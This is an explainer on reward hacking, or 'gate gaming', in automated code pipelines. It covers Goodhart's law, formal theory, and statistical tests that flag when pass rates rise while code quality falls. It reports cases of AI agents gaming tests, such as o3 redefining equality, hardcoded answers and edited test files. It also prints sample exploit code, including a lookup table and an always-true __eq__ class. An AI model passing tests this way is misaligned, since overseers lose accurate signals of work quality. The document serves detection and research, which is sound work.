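# Gate gaming in automated code pipelines: detecting when the pass rate rises while quality falls

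## What a gate checks, and what it means to game one

An automated code pipeline is a chain of programs that takes a request for software, has a machine write the code, and keeps or rejects the result with little or no human judgement. It uses a *gate*, an automated check that code must pass before the pipeline accepts, selects or rewards it. Most gates are test suites. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected. Few people read all the code such a pipeline produces, so they easily come to judge its quality by the *pass rate*, the share that passes.

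A pass rate can rise because the code got better or because the system that writes the code got better at passing. *Gate gaming* means getting code through a gate without delivering what the gate exists to check. Many researchers call it reward hacking, a machine learning term whose meaning they still dispute.

### From request to accepted code

Suppose a developer wants a function `minutes(text)` that turns a duration such as "2h 15m" into a number of minutes. The description adds that either part may be missing, so "3h" and "45m" are valid too. A coding agent, which is a language model with permission to edit files and run commands, reads the description and writes a first version. It then runs these tests:

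```python
assert minutes("2h 15m") == 135
assert minutes("1h 05m") == 65
assert minutes("0h 40m") == 40
```

If one of the three checks fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. Once all three pass, it submits the code, the pipeline runs its own checks, and the function joins the codebase. *Visible tests* are tests that the agent can run, or whose results it sees, while it works. *Held-out tests* cover the same task, but the agent never sees them and they are used only for measurement.

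Commercial pipelines chain several gates. InfoQ's *The Importance of Pipeline Quality Gates and How to Implement Them* describes a typical sequence of style rules, unit tests (small tests of single functions), security scans and trial deployments. In its example, all unit tests must pass and together they must execute 90% of the code. Code can meet both conditions even if the tests leave out half of what the developer asked for.

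"Pass rate" can mean either the share of outputs that pass the whole gate or the share of tests that a single output passes. The two can differ widely. If every output passes 95% of its tests but the gate requires all of them, the pass rate per test is 95% and the pass rate per output is zero.

### Where the pass rate becomes a target

A pass rate that people merely look at does little harm. It starts to shape the code at three points.

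The earliest is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) explains that code suits this method because unit tests score attempts easily and consistently, but warns that poorly guarded tests leave the rewards open to hacking. If the tests are the whole reward, an attempt that rewrote the test file earns the same score as one that solved the task, and training makes the model more likely to do either again.

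Pressure to game a gate also arises without training, when an outer program has an agent write many versions and chooses which to keep. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared three such search programs. AIDE grows a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Autoresearch refines a single line of versions and keeps the best scorer so far, while Linear returns the last version. If one version in fifty passes by a shortcut and the other forty-nine are honest attempts that fail, a search that keeps the best score will keep the shortcut.

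A repository, the shared store of a project's code, can also have a gate. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that merges a proposed change, called a pull request, as soon as all required reviews and checks pass. If a team requires no human review, passing the checks is enough. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months under similar rules. People could review a change but did not have to, few gates blocked a merge, and agents often merged their own work. The agents also wrote the tests and the configuration that runs them, so they built the gate that their own code had to pass. Lopopolo defends this arrangement by arguing that, at this volume, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work.

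The software company StrongDM forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the company's agents soon found that `return true` passes a narrowly written test. An agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match whatever the code does. StrongDM responded by writing user stories, often kept outside the codebase, and having a language model estimate how many runs would satisfy a user. A language model that grades code in this way, or decides whether a run gamed its gate, is called a *model judge*.

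### Passing and being good

Checking whether a pass reflects quality requires a *reference measure*, a measure of quality that takes more work to apply and that the pipeline does not optimise, such as held-out tests or human review. Comparing the gate's result with the reference measure gives four possible outcomes.

| | Good by the reference measure | Bad by the reference measure |
|---|---|---|
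| **Passes the gate** | Sound pass | False pass |
| **Fails the gate** | Good code, wrongly rejected | Bad code, rightly rejected |

A *false pass* is an output that passes the gate and fails the reference measure. The *gap* is the score on the gate minus the score on the reference measure at one time. Take 100 submissions, with 60 sound passes, 20 false passes, 5 good submissions wrongly rejected and 15 bad ones rightly rejected. The pass rate is 80%, the share of good code is 65%, and the gap is 15 points. The 60 sound passes count on both sides and cancel, which leaves

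gap = share of false passes − share of wrongly rejected good code.

So the gap understates the number of false passes whenever the gate also rejects good code. If the gate wrongly rejected 20 submissions and rightly rejected none, the gap would be zero despite the 20 false passes.

### Four causes of a false pass

**Deliberate exploitation.** The agent goes after the check itself, by editing the tests or by storing their answers:

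```python
def minutes(text):
    return {"2h 15m": 135, "1h 05m": 65, "0h 40m": 40}.get(text, 0)
```

This passes all three tests and returns 0 for every other duration. Real cases are often more elaborate. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's o3 replaced the equality operator in a software library so that the scorer's comparison of the model's answer with the correct one always came out true. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes another trick, defining a helper called `assertEqual` that raises no error when two values differ.

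**Code fitted to the tests, without intent to cheat.** The agent writes real logic, but the tests determine how far the logic goes:

```python
def minutes(text):
    h, m = text.split()
    return int(h[:-1]) * 60 + int(m[:-1])
```

The function handles any duration with two parts correctly but crashes on "3h". The description mentioned that case, but no test covered it, and the agent stopped when the tests passed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a similar kind of code, which it calls a heuristic solution. One program computed the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, on the guess that most large test cases had that answer. The paper classes such code as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since it might be a best effort. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a larger version, in which agents put the tested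 behaviour into a demonstration app and left the required library unused or unwritten.

**Plain inability.** The agent attempts the whole job and makes a mistake that the tests miss:

```python
def minutes(text):
    h = re.search(r"(\d)h", text)
    m = re.search(r"(\d+)m", text)
    return (int(h[1]) * 60 if h else 0) + (int(m[1]) if m else 0)
```

This code handles missing parts, but its pattern for hours captures only one digit, so "12h 30m" yields 150 instead of 750. Gabor and colleagues saw honest attempts of this kind pass the visible tests and then fail a held-out one, either because the code overlooked an unusual input or because it was correct but too slow for the largest case.

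**A defective gate.** Sometimes the fault lies in the test:

```python
assert minutes("1h 30m") == 130   # the right answer is 90
```

If this line were the only test, a function that joined the digits would pass and a correct one would fail, so a single typo would cause both kinds of error in the table. EvilGenie's programming problems contained real examples. One problem requires any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For one input, a vast number of pairs qualify, but the checker accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent is unlikely to pass such a problem without copying the expected answer. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded answers on four of the nine defective problems and on about one of the 145 sound ones. Nine problems is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a defective gate can lead agents to game it as well as let errors through.

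The causes need different repairs. Write-protecting the test files stops an agent from editing them but doesn't fix the one-digit slip, which needs a wider range of tests or a better model. If a test's expected answer is wrong, someone has to correct it. The gap doesn't show which repair is needed, because a lookup table and an accidental bug can produce the same held-out score.

### What counts as gaming

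Nobody disputes the lookup table. On the other cases authors part ways, and each usage of "reward hacking" suits a different kind of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking by test outcomes. They subtract an agent's pass rate on held-out tests from its pass rate on visible ones and count any positive difference as reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests only combine features the specification already demands, so a faithful program would pass both sets. This definition is practical because it requires only two test suites, and nobody has to read code or guess at motives. But it can also count cases where a program falls short of its specification because the agent could not do better. The finding in SpecBench that weaker models have larger gaps fits inability at least as well as it fits gaming. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) likewise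 separates the gap, a difference in test outcomes, from direct observation of hardcoding or tampering.

One can instead measure gaming by counting acts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution is correct, because the agents' instructions forbade such edits whatever their result. An audit of the files can detect these edits, including cases that no comparison of scores would reveal. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* has a separate label for runs in which the model overwrote its tests but still solved the problem. Those runs are sound passes in the table above.

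The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* would reserve the term more strictly for a model that earns high reward, from the function that trained it, through a strategy its developers did not want. It calls cheating on a task set in a prompt "task gaming". The distinction matters for repairs because training on documents that merely describe reward hacking can induce task gaming, and in that case there is no faulty reward to fix. Identifying reward hacking in this strict sense requires knowing the training reward and the developers' aim as well as the model's behavior, so an outside researcher who does not know the reward can measure only task gaming. METR concedes this point in a footnote, since its evaluations give the model no reward, but it keeps the broad usage and takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training. Ma and colleagues don't call the behavior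 in their demonstration apps reward hacking, for a different reason. Their tests were accurate and a correct program passed every one, so in their view the agents had no flawed signal to exploit.

The strictest use of the term requires intent. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for judging intent. Model judges at the company Scale AI read the record of each passing run and classify the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A violation requires evidence of a concrete mechanism, of a knowing choice (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and of an actual or intended effect on the grade. This usage is closest to the ordinary meaning of cheating, but it takes the most work to apply.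 Two of the paper's authors independently sorted 39 runs into the three classes and agreed on 31. Some cases can't be clearly classified. METR saw agents search for stored answers that did not exist and counted this as reward hacking, but was unsure whether it was cheating.

Gate gaming, as defined at the outset, depends on how code passes the gate, whatever the motive. The lookup table and the function that covered only what the tests checked both count as gaming, but the one-digit slip does not.

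### Goodhart's law and Grove's paired indicators

Gate gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A pass rate may track quality well until people start selecting on it. Selection then favours anything that raises the rate, including changes that don't improve quality. In this form the law is only qualitative, and it doesn't predict whether quality will fall or just improve more slowly than the measure.

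Managers had a practical response by 1983, the year Goodreads gives for the first edition of *High Output Management* by Andrew Grove of the chip maker Intel. In Grove's warehouse example, a manager who watches inventory closely will drive it down, which is good until stocks are so low that any change in demand causes a shortage. In the passage *Leadership Library* quotes, Grove advises pairing indicators "so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured", and adds that an indicator of quantity should be paired with one that stresses the quality of the work. The warehouse manager therefore tracks shortages as well as inventory, and restocks when shortages rise.

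For a code pipeline, the pass rate is the quantity indicator, and the reference measure is paired with it. The *paired delta* is the pair of changes in these measures between the same two periods or versions. The simplest detector that uses it is the *sign rule*, which raises an alarm when the pass rate rises and quality falls. Grove wanted to keep managers from overreacting to one number, and nobody in the warehouse was cheating. The warehouse manager can also restock without asking why the shelves are empty, but an engineer who sees the pass rate rise and quality fall must find out which of the four causes is responsible before choosing a repair.

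## What theory predicts when a measure is optimised

Several researchers have put Goodhart's law into mathematical form to find out when optimising a measure lowers quality, when quality levels off, and when it keeps improving. Most of them write about reinforcement learning and use its terms. The *proxy* is the score that training raises, the *true reward* is what the designers want, and a *policy* is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing actions. In a code pipeline, these correspond to the gate's score, the quality of the code, and the agent's way of writing it.

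### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if two policies exist such that moving from the first to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With J for a policy's average reward, the condition is

J_proxy(second) > J_proxy(first) and J_true(second) < J_true(first).

Their example of a robot that cleans three rooms carries over to a gate of three tests. Each test checks one feature and adds one point to the score. If users value the features at 1, 1.5 and 2, and every version of the program either has a feature or lacks it, the gate is safe, because any two features together are worth more than any one alone. If the third feature is worth 3 instead, a version with only that feature scores one point and is worth 3, while a version with the other two scores two points and is worth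 2.5. Switching from the first version to the second raises the score and lowers the value, so the gate is hackable.

Even the safe gate stops being safe when the agent's output varies. A coding agent doesn't produce the same program every time, so each feature has some probability of working. With the earlier values of 1, 1.5 and 2, suppose an update to the agent makes the first feature work 15 percentage points more often and the third 10 percentage points less often. The average score rises by 0.05, while the average value falls by 0.05.

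Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with nearly every proxy. If the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. Both rewards are linear in how often the policy takes each action, so each has a single direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The same holds among policies that already score close to the maximum, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

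Skalse and colleagues show, however, that a non-trivial safe proxy always exists if the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that their proof also requires that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line.

The theorem implies that practically any test suite allows a higher score with lower quality, which is the pattern the sign rule looks for. It doesn't establish how often a real search will produce that pattern. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that the definition counts excellent behaviour with a low score as evidence against a proxy, even when a search for high scores would be unlikely to find that behaviour.

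### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. It gives examples from wind speeds and school tests, but each variant has a counterpart in code.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever luck went into it. Suppose a gate runs each version of the `minutes` function on its own random draw of twenty durations:

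```python
score = sum(minutes(t) == answer[t] for t in random.sample(cases, 20))
```

If sixteen versions of a function each handle 90% of all durations, each has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of getting all twenty test durations right. On average, about two of the sixteen will look perfect, but a pipeline that keeps one of them will still have a function that fails on 10% of durations.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection leaves the range in which the measure was informative. Among ordinary functions, shorter ones tend to be easier to read, so a style gate might favour short code. The shortest of a thousand candidates could look like this:

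```python
minutes=lambda t:sum(int(x[:-1])*(60 if x[-1]=='h'else 1)for x in t.split())
```

It gives the right answers, but few people would want to maintain it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

In *causal* Goodhart, the people in charge act on the measure and break its link with the goal. A team might notice that its modules with many tests have few bugs, because careful developers write more tests and also make fewer mistakes. It then has a script write tests for the remaining modules:

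```python
for t in samples:
    print(f"assert minutes({t!r}) == {minutes(t)}")
```

The script records the function's current output as the expected answer. The number of tests rises without anyone taking more care, and any existing bug becomes part of the specification. The script would turn the earlier version's bug of reading only one digit of the hours into a test requiring "12h 30m" to equal 150 minutes.

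*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case where the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to corrupt the measure, and name it after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. An agent that earns reward for passing tests might write:

```python
class Anything(int):
    def __eq__(self, other): return True

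def minutes(text): return Anything(0)
```

Every comparison with an expected answer now returns true. Only this variant needs an agent working against the check. The other three can create a gap between the pass rate and quality even when nobody cheats, and the regressional one is simple enough to calculate.

### The best of sixteen

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the gate's score is quality plus independent noise with the same variance. The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

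The quality of that candidate follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation. With everything measured from the mean,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half. The winner's quality therefore averages about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is luck. The same arithmetic works for any number of candidates:

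| Candidates | Score of the one kept | Its true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As the number of candidates rises from 4 to 1,000, the gap between score and quality triples, and so does quality. A detector that looks for a drop in quality will therefore never raise an alarm, even though half of every gain in the score is noise. It's debatable whether it should raise one, since the best of 1,000 is better code than the best of 4. The mistake is to read the whole score as quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here, someone who knows the size of the noise can estimate quality by halving the score.

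Gao and colleagues conclude from the formula that the true reward would always rise with the proxy if noise of this kind were the only problem. But they then report experiments in which the true reward falls.

### Curves that rise, peak and fall

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model against the reward model's score. Measuring the effect on real preferences takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

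They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start. It behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d = √KL. Drawing n answers and keeping the best gives KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.35 for 16 answers and 2.43 for 1,000.

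The gold score, counted from its starting level, followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β, fitted separately for each method, represent the initial gain and the loss that builds up against it. Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

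For best-of-n, the decline can be very hard to notice because d grows slowly with n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 150 candidates. It is less than 5% below its peak at 1,000 candidates, and the whole gain is gone only at about 24 million. In reinforcement learning d grows much faster, since KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using d to compare the two methods. Their curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

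Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n on data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline gentler, while a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. They attribute part of the shortfall to regressional Goodhart and the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length. Gao and colleagues also calculate, on simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model at k points during optimisation would add βd ln k to the final score. Writing fresh tests during a long optimisation run might help in a similar way, but their experiments don't cover that.

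How far the curves apply to code is uncertain. The gold score came from a model, so the curves leave out any difference between that model and real people. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Test suites add another difficulty, because an agent that discovers a trick like the `Anything` class goes from a partial score to a full one in a single step. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments on non-language tasks in which the true reward rose for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

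### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. Once the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

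A limit on total effort produces the same effect. Suppose an agent divides its effort between features the tests check closely and features they check lightly, completing them to degrees x and y respectively, with x + y at most 1. The gate's score is x + 0.5y, but the value to users is x + 2y. The directions in which these two quantities increase fastest are about 37° apart.

| | x | y | Gate's score | Value to users |
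|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Budget used up | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Highest score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent improves both heavily and lightly tested features until the budget runs out. After that, it can raise the score only by shifting effort from the lightly tested features to the heavily tested ones.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Optimisation should stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the example, a bound of 37° sets the threshold at 60% of that rate. The proxy rises at 100% of the fastest rate in the first stretch and 32% in the second, so the rule stops the agent when the budget is used up, with the value at its peak. But the team has to supply θ in advance. If it wrongly believed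 the angle was at most 15°, it would set the threshold at 26% and let the agent carry on to the end.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which suggests that a decline is common but not inevitable, though the share depends on their mix of worlds. The stopping rule prevented every drop when given a correct angle θ, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, so a code pipeline would need a reference measure before it could apply the rule.

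Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that hardly any proxy in real use could meet Skalse's definition. They start instead from a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars behave as human drivers would. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and also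 describes it as less strict than Skalse's.

The conclusion can depend on the baseline. In the budget example, the value to users ends at 1.0, above its starting value of 0.6, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking if the starting point is the base policy. But the sign rule, applied to the last two rows of the table, would raise an alarm because the value fell from 1.4 to 1.0.

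Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement. With r for the correlation and both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy's usual behaviour. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. In all five test environments, training with a penalty on χ² raised the true reward above the base policy's, while training without a penalty pushed it below.

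Using the bound requires choosing a base policy and estimating r, which again means measuring true quality on a sample of ordinary output. The bound also covers only behaviour that the base policy shows at least occasionally. If an agent never redefined equality before optimisation, the bound offers no protection against it starting to do so.

### Both rise, quality levels off, or quality falls

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces the different outcomes to how often a measure makes very large errors. It models the score as quality plus an error, and examines what happens to quality among candidates above a cut-off as the cut-off rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on quality.

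Score and quality both keep rising when large errors are rare enough, as with the normally distributed noise in the best-of-16 example. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for normal distributions, this holds even when error and quality are related, as long as quality varies more than error. But the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates falls towards zero. A team that watched only this correlation would conclude that the gate had stopped working, even though its code was still improving.

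When quality has an upper limit and the measurement error doesn't, average quality levels off as the cut-off gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive this for quality between 0 and 1 and an error that follows an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common than in a normal distribution. Beyond a certain point, a stricter cut-off selects items with larger errors but the same average quality.

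Quality falls only if huge errors are much more common than outstanding quality, or if the largest errors occur in the worst code. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the decline for errors that follow a power law, where even a high overall correlation does little to prevent it. By their estimate, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can't safely be used to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the best-of-16 example the correlation was only 0.71, yet quality rose without limit because the errors were normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly where quality is low, and average quality falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises.

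A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so results about unlimited scores apply to test suites only by analogy. Among programs that pass every test, the share that cheated depends on how often honest attempts succeed as well as how often shortcuts do. Suppose 10% of attempts at an easy task pass honestly and another 1% pass through a shortcut. One in eleven passing programs then uses the shortcut. On a harder task, where only 0.1% pass honestly and the shortcut works as often as before, ten in eleven do. A pipeline that keeps only programs with full marks will therefore keep mostly cheats from the harder task, even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat.

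## How to compare changes in pass rate and quality, and how much data it takes

Theory allows quality to rise, level off or fall while a pass rate climbs, so a team has to measure which is happening. Let P be the pass rate per output, and q the share of passing outputs that the reference measure calls good. Multiplying them gives two shares of all outputs:

accepted good work = P × q

false passes = P × (1 − q)

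Suppose a pipeline attempts 1,000 tasks in one month and 1,000 similar tasks in the next, with an update to the agent in between.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pass | 600 | 750 | +150 |
| Good outputs among them | 480 | 510 | +30 |
| False passes | 120 | 240 | +120 |
| P | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| q | 80% | 68% | −12 points |

Because p rose and q fell, the sign rule raises an alarm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states the same condition for any score and any independent measure of quality, but warns that it misses cases where a system has exploited its gate from the start or where the score rises while quality stays the same. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that a model judge gave to a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended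 to pass. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so the sign rule would have raised no alarm.

### What the share is a share of

The verdict also depends on whether the denominator is passing outputs or all tasks. Quality among passing outputs fell from 80% to 68%, but accepted good work rose from 48% to 51% of all 1,000 tasks. A sign rule that used P × q instead of q would raise no alarm here. The two rules disagree whenever P grows by a larger factor than q shrinks. Here P grew by a factor of 1.25, so accepted good work would have risen for any new q above 64%.

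Which figure matters depends on how much harm a false pass does. If a good output adds 1 to the total value and a false pass subtracts c, the total goes from 480 − 120c to 510 − 240c, so the update is an improvement only if c is below 0.25. A team that throws its prototypes away may be happy with the update, but a team that has to find 240 hidden faults in a payment system probably won't be.

An experiment on legal questions shows the opposite disagreement. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, and none for being right. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% across 320 yes-or-no questions, but rose from 55.6% to 65.7% among those the model answered in the required format. The two measures diverged because the share answered in that format dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%, and only the first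 measure counts the remaining questions as wrong. A detector that used only the answered questions would have shown reward and quality rising together. The 65.7% figure rests on about 35 answers and has a 95% interval of 49% to 79%. Part of the drop in answered questions may also come from a length limit that cut off the model's final line.

q is the natural measure for someone who has to rely on accepted code, since it is the chance that a passing output is good. A report should give it alongside P × q, because a reader who sees only one could miss a large opposite change in the other.

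### How often chance raises the alarm

Even if the update changed nothing, both measures will move a little, because each month brings different tasks and the agent's output varies. The observed pass rate will rise half the time, and observed quality will fall half the time. If the two errors are independent, both will happen a quarter of the time. A team that compares every week with the week before would get about 13 false alarms a year.

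The errors in the two measures may not be independent. If quality is the share of all outputs that are good, a batch of easy tasks raises both measures, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors cuts the false-alarm rate to one in six. A real improvement in the pass rate increases the false-alarm rate. When P is almost certain to rise and q hasn't changed, the rule raises a false alarm whenever noise lowers the measured q, which happens half the time. This may well be the usual situation, since teams update their agents to raise the pass rate.

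A team can measure its own false-alarm rate by comparing an agent with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that takes two samples from one unchanged model and checks that the method finds no difference between them. For a code pipeline, the team would run the same agent twice, repeat this many times, and count how often the sign rule raises an alarm.

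### How many audits a real fall takes

The gate runs on every output, but the reference measure usually covers only a sample. Call each application of it to a passing output an audit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard errors for this kind of data by treating the tasks as random draws from a larger population. For a share s measured on n independent tasks,

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n).

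The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared errors.

With 100 audited passes per month, the standard errors of 80% and 68% are 4.0 and 4.7 points, which combine to 6.1 points. The 12-point fall is about 1.95 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 required for a 5% two-sided test, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to 24 points. The 15-point rise in P is more than seven standard errors because P is measured on all the tasks. Nearly all the uncertainty in the paired delta therefore comes from the audits.

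*Power* is the chance that a test detects a change of a given size. At 1.95 standard errors the power is only about 50%, so a second team with the same agent and the same true fall could easily find nothing. Miller gives a general formula for the sample a test needs. For two separate samples of equal size, a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, it becomes

audits per period = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)².

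| True change in q | Audits needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 68% | about 210 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small falls take many audits to detect. With 100 audits per period, a team has 80% power only against falls of about 18 points or more. In the example, even auditing all 600 passes from the first month wouldn't be enough to test reliably for a 5-point fall.

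These figures assume that tasks are independent, but tasks in code pipelines often come in groups. Ten changes to one repository share its conventions and its gaps in testing, so if one is a false pass, the others are more likely to be false passes too. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that standard errors that allow for such groups were about three times as large as the usual ones. With standard errors three times as large, a team needs nine times as many audits to reach the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for grouping by resampling whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases, and cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. A software team could similarly resample whole repositories.

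### When gaming is rare

A low false-alarm rate is important because most periods contain no gaming, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose gaming occurs in 5% of periods, and the sign rule catches 70% of those cases and raises false alarms in 25% of the rest. Over 1,000 periods, it catches 35 of the 50 periods with gaming and raises about 238 false alarms in the other 950, so about 13% of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, as it is when the pass rate really rises, about 7% are correct.

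Requiring a statistically significant fall in q greatly reduces false alarms. With a one-sided 5% test and a pass rate that is as likely to fall as to rise, the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. If the rule still catches 70% of the gaming, 60% of its alarms are correct. But a stricter test misses more real falls on the same data, so the team must audit more to keep catching 70%. Even with a catch rate of 50%, about half the alarms would be correct, up from 13%.

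The absence of an alarm from the sign rule is also weak evidence against gaming. Under the original figures, gaming occurs in 15 of the roughly 728 periods without an alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the probability of gaming from 5% to about 2%, but a team that started out unsure whether its agent games the gate has learned fairly little.

### Rerunning the same tasks

Much of the noise in these comparisons comes from drawing different tasks each time. A team can remove this source of noise by running both versions of the agent on the same fixed set of tasks and applying the reference measure to every output.

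| | Good after the update | Bad after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Good before** | 200 | 40 |
| **Bad before** | 20 | 40 |

Quality falls from 80% to 73.3%. McNemar's test, published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only the 60 tasks whose result changed. If the two versions are equally good, a change is as likely to go one way as the other. With b for the tasks that turned bad and c for those that turned good,

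z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 20) / √60 ≈ 2.6.

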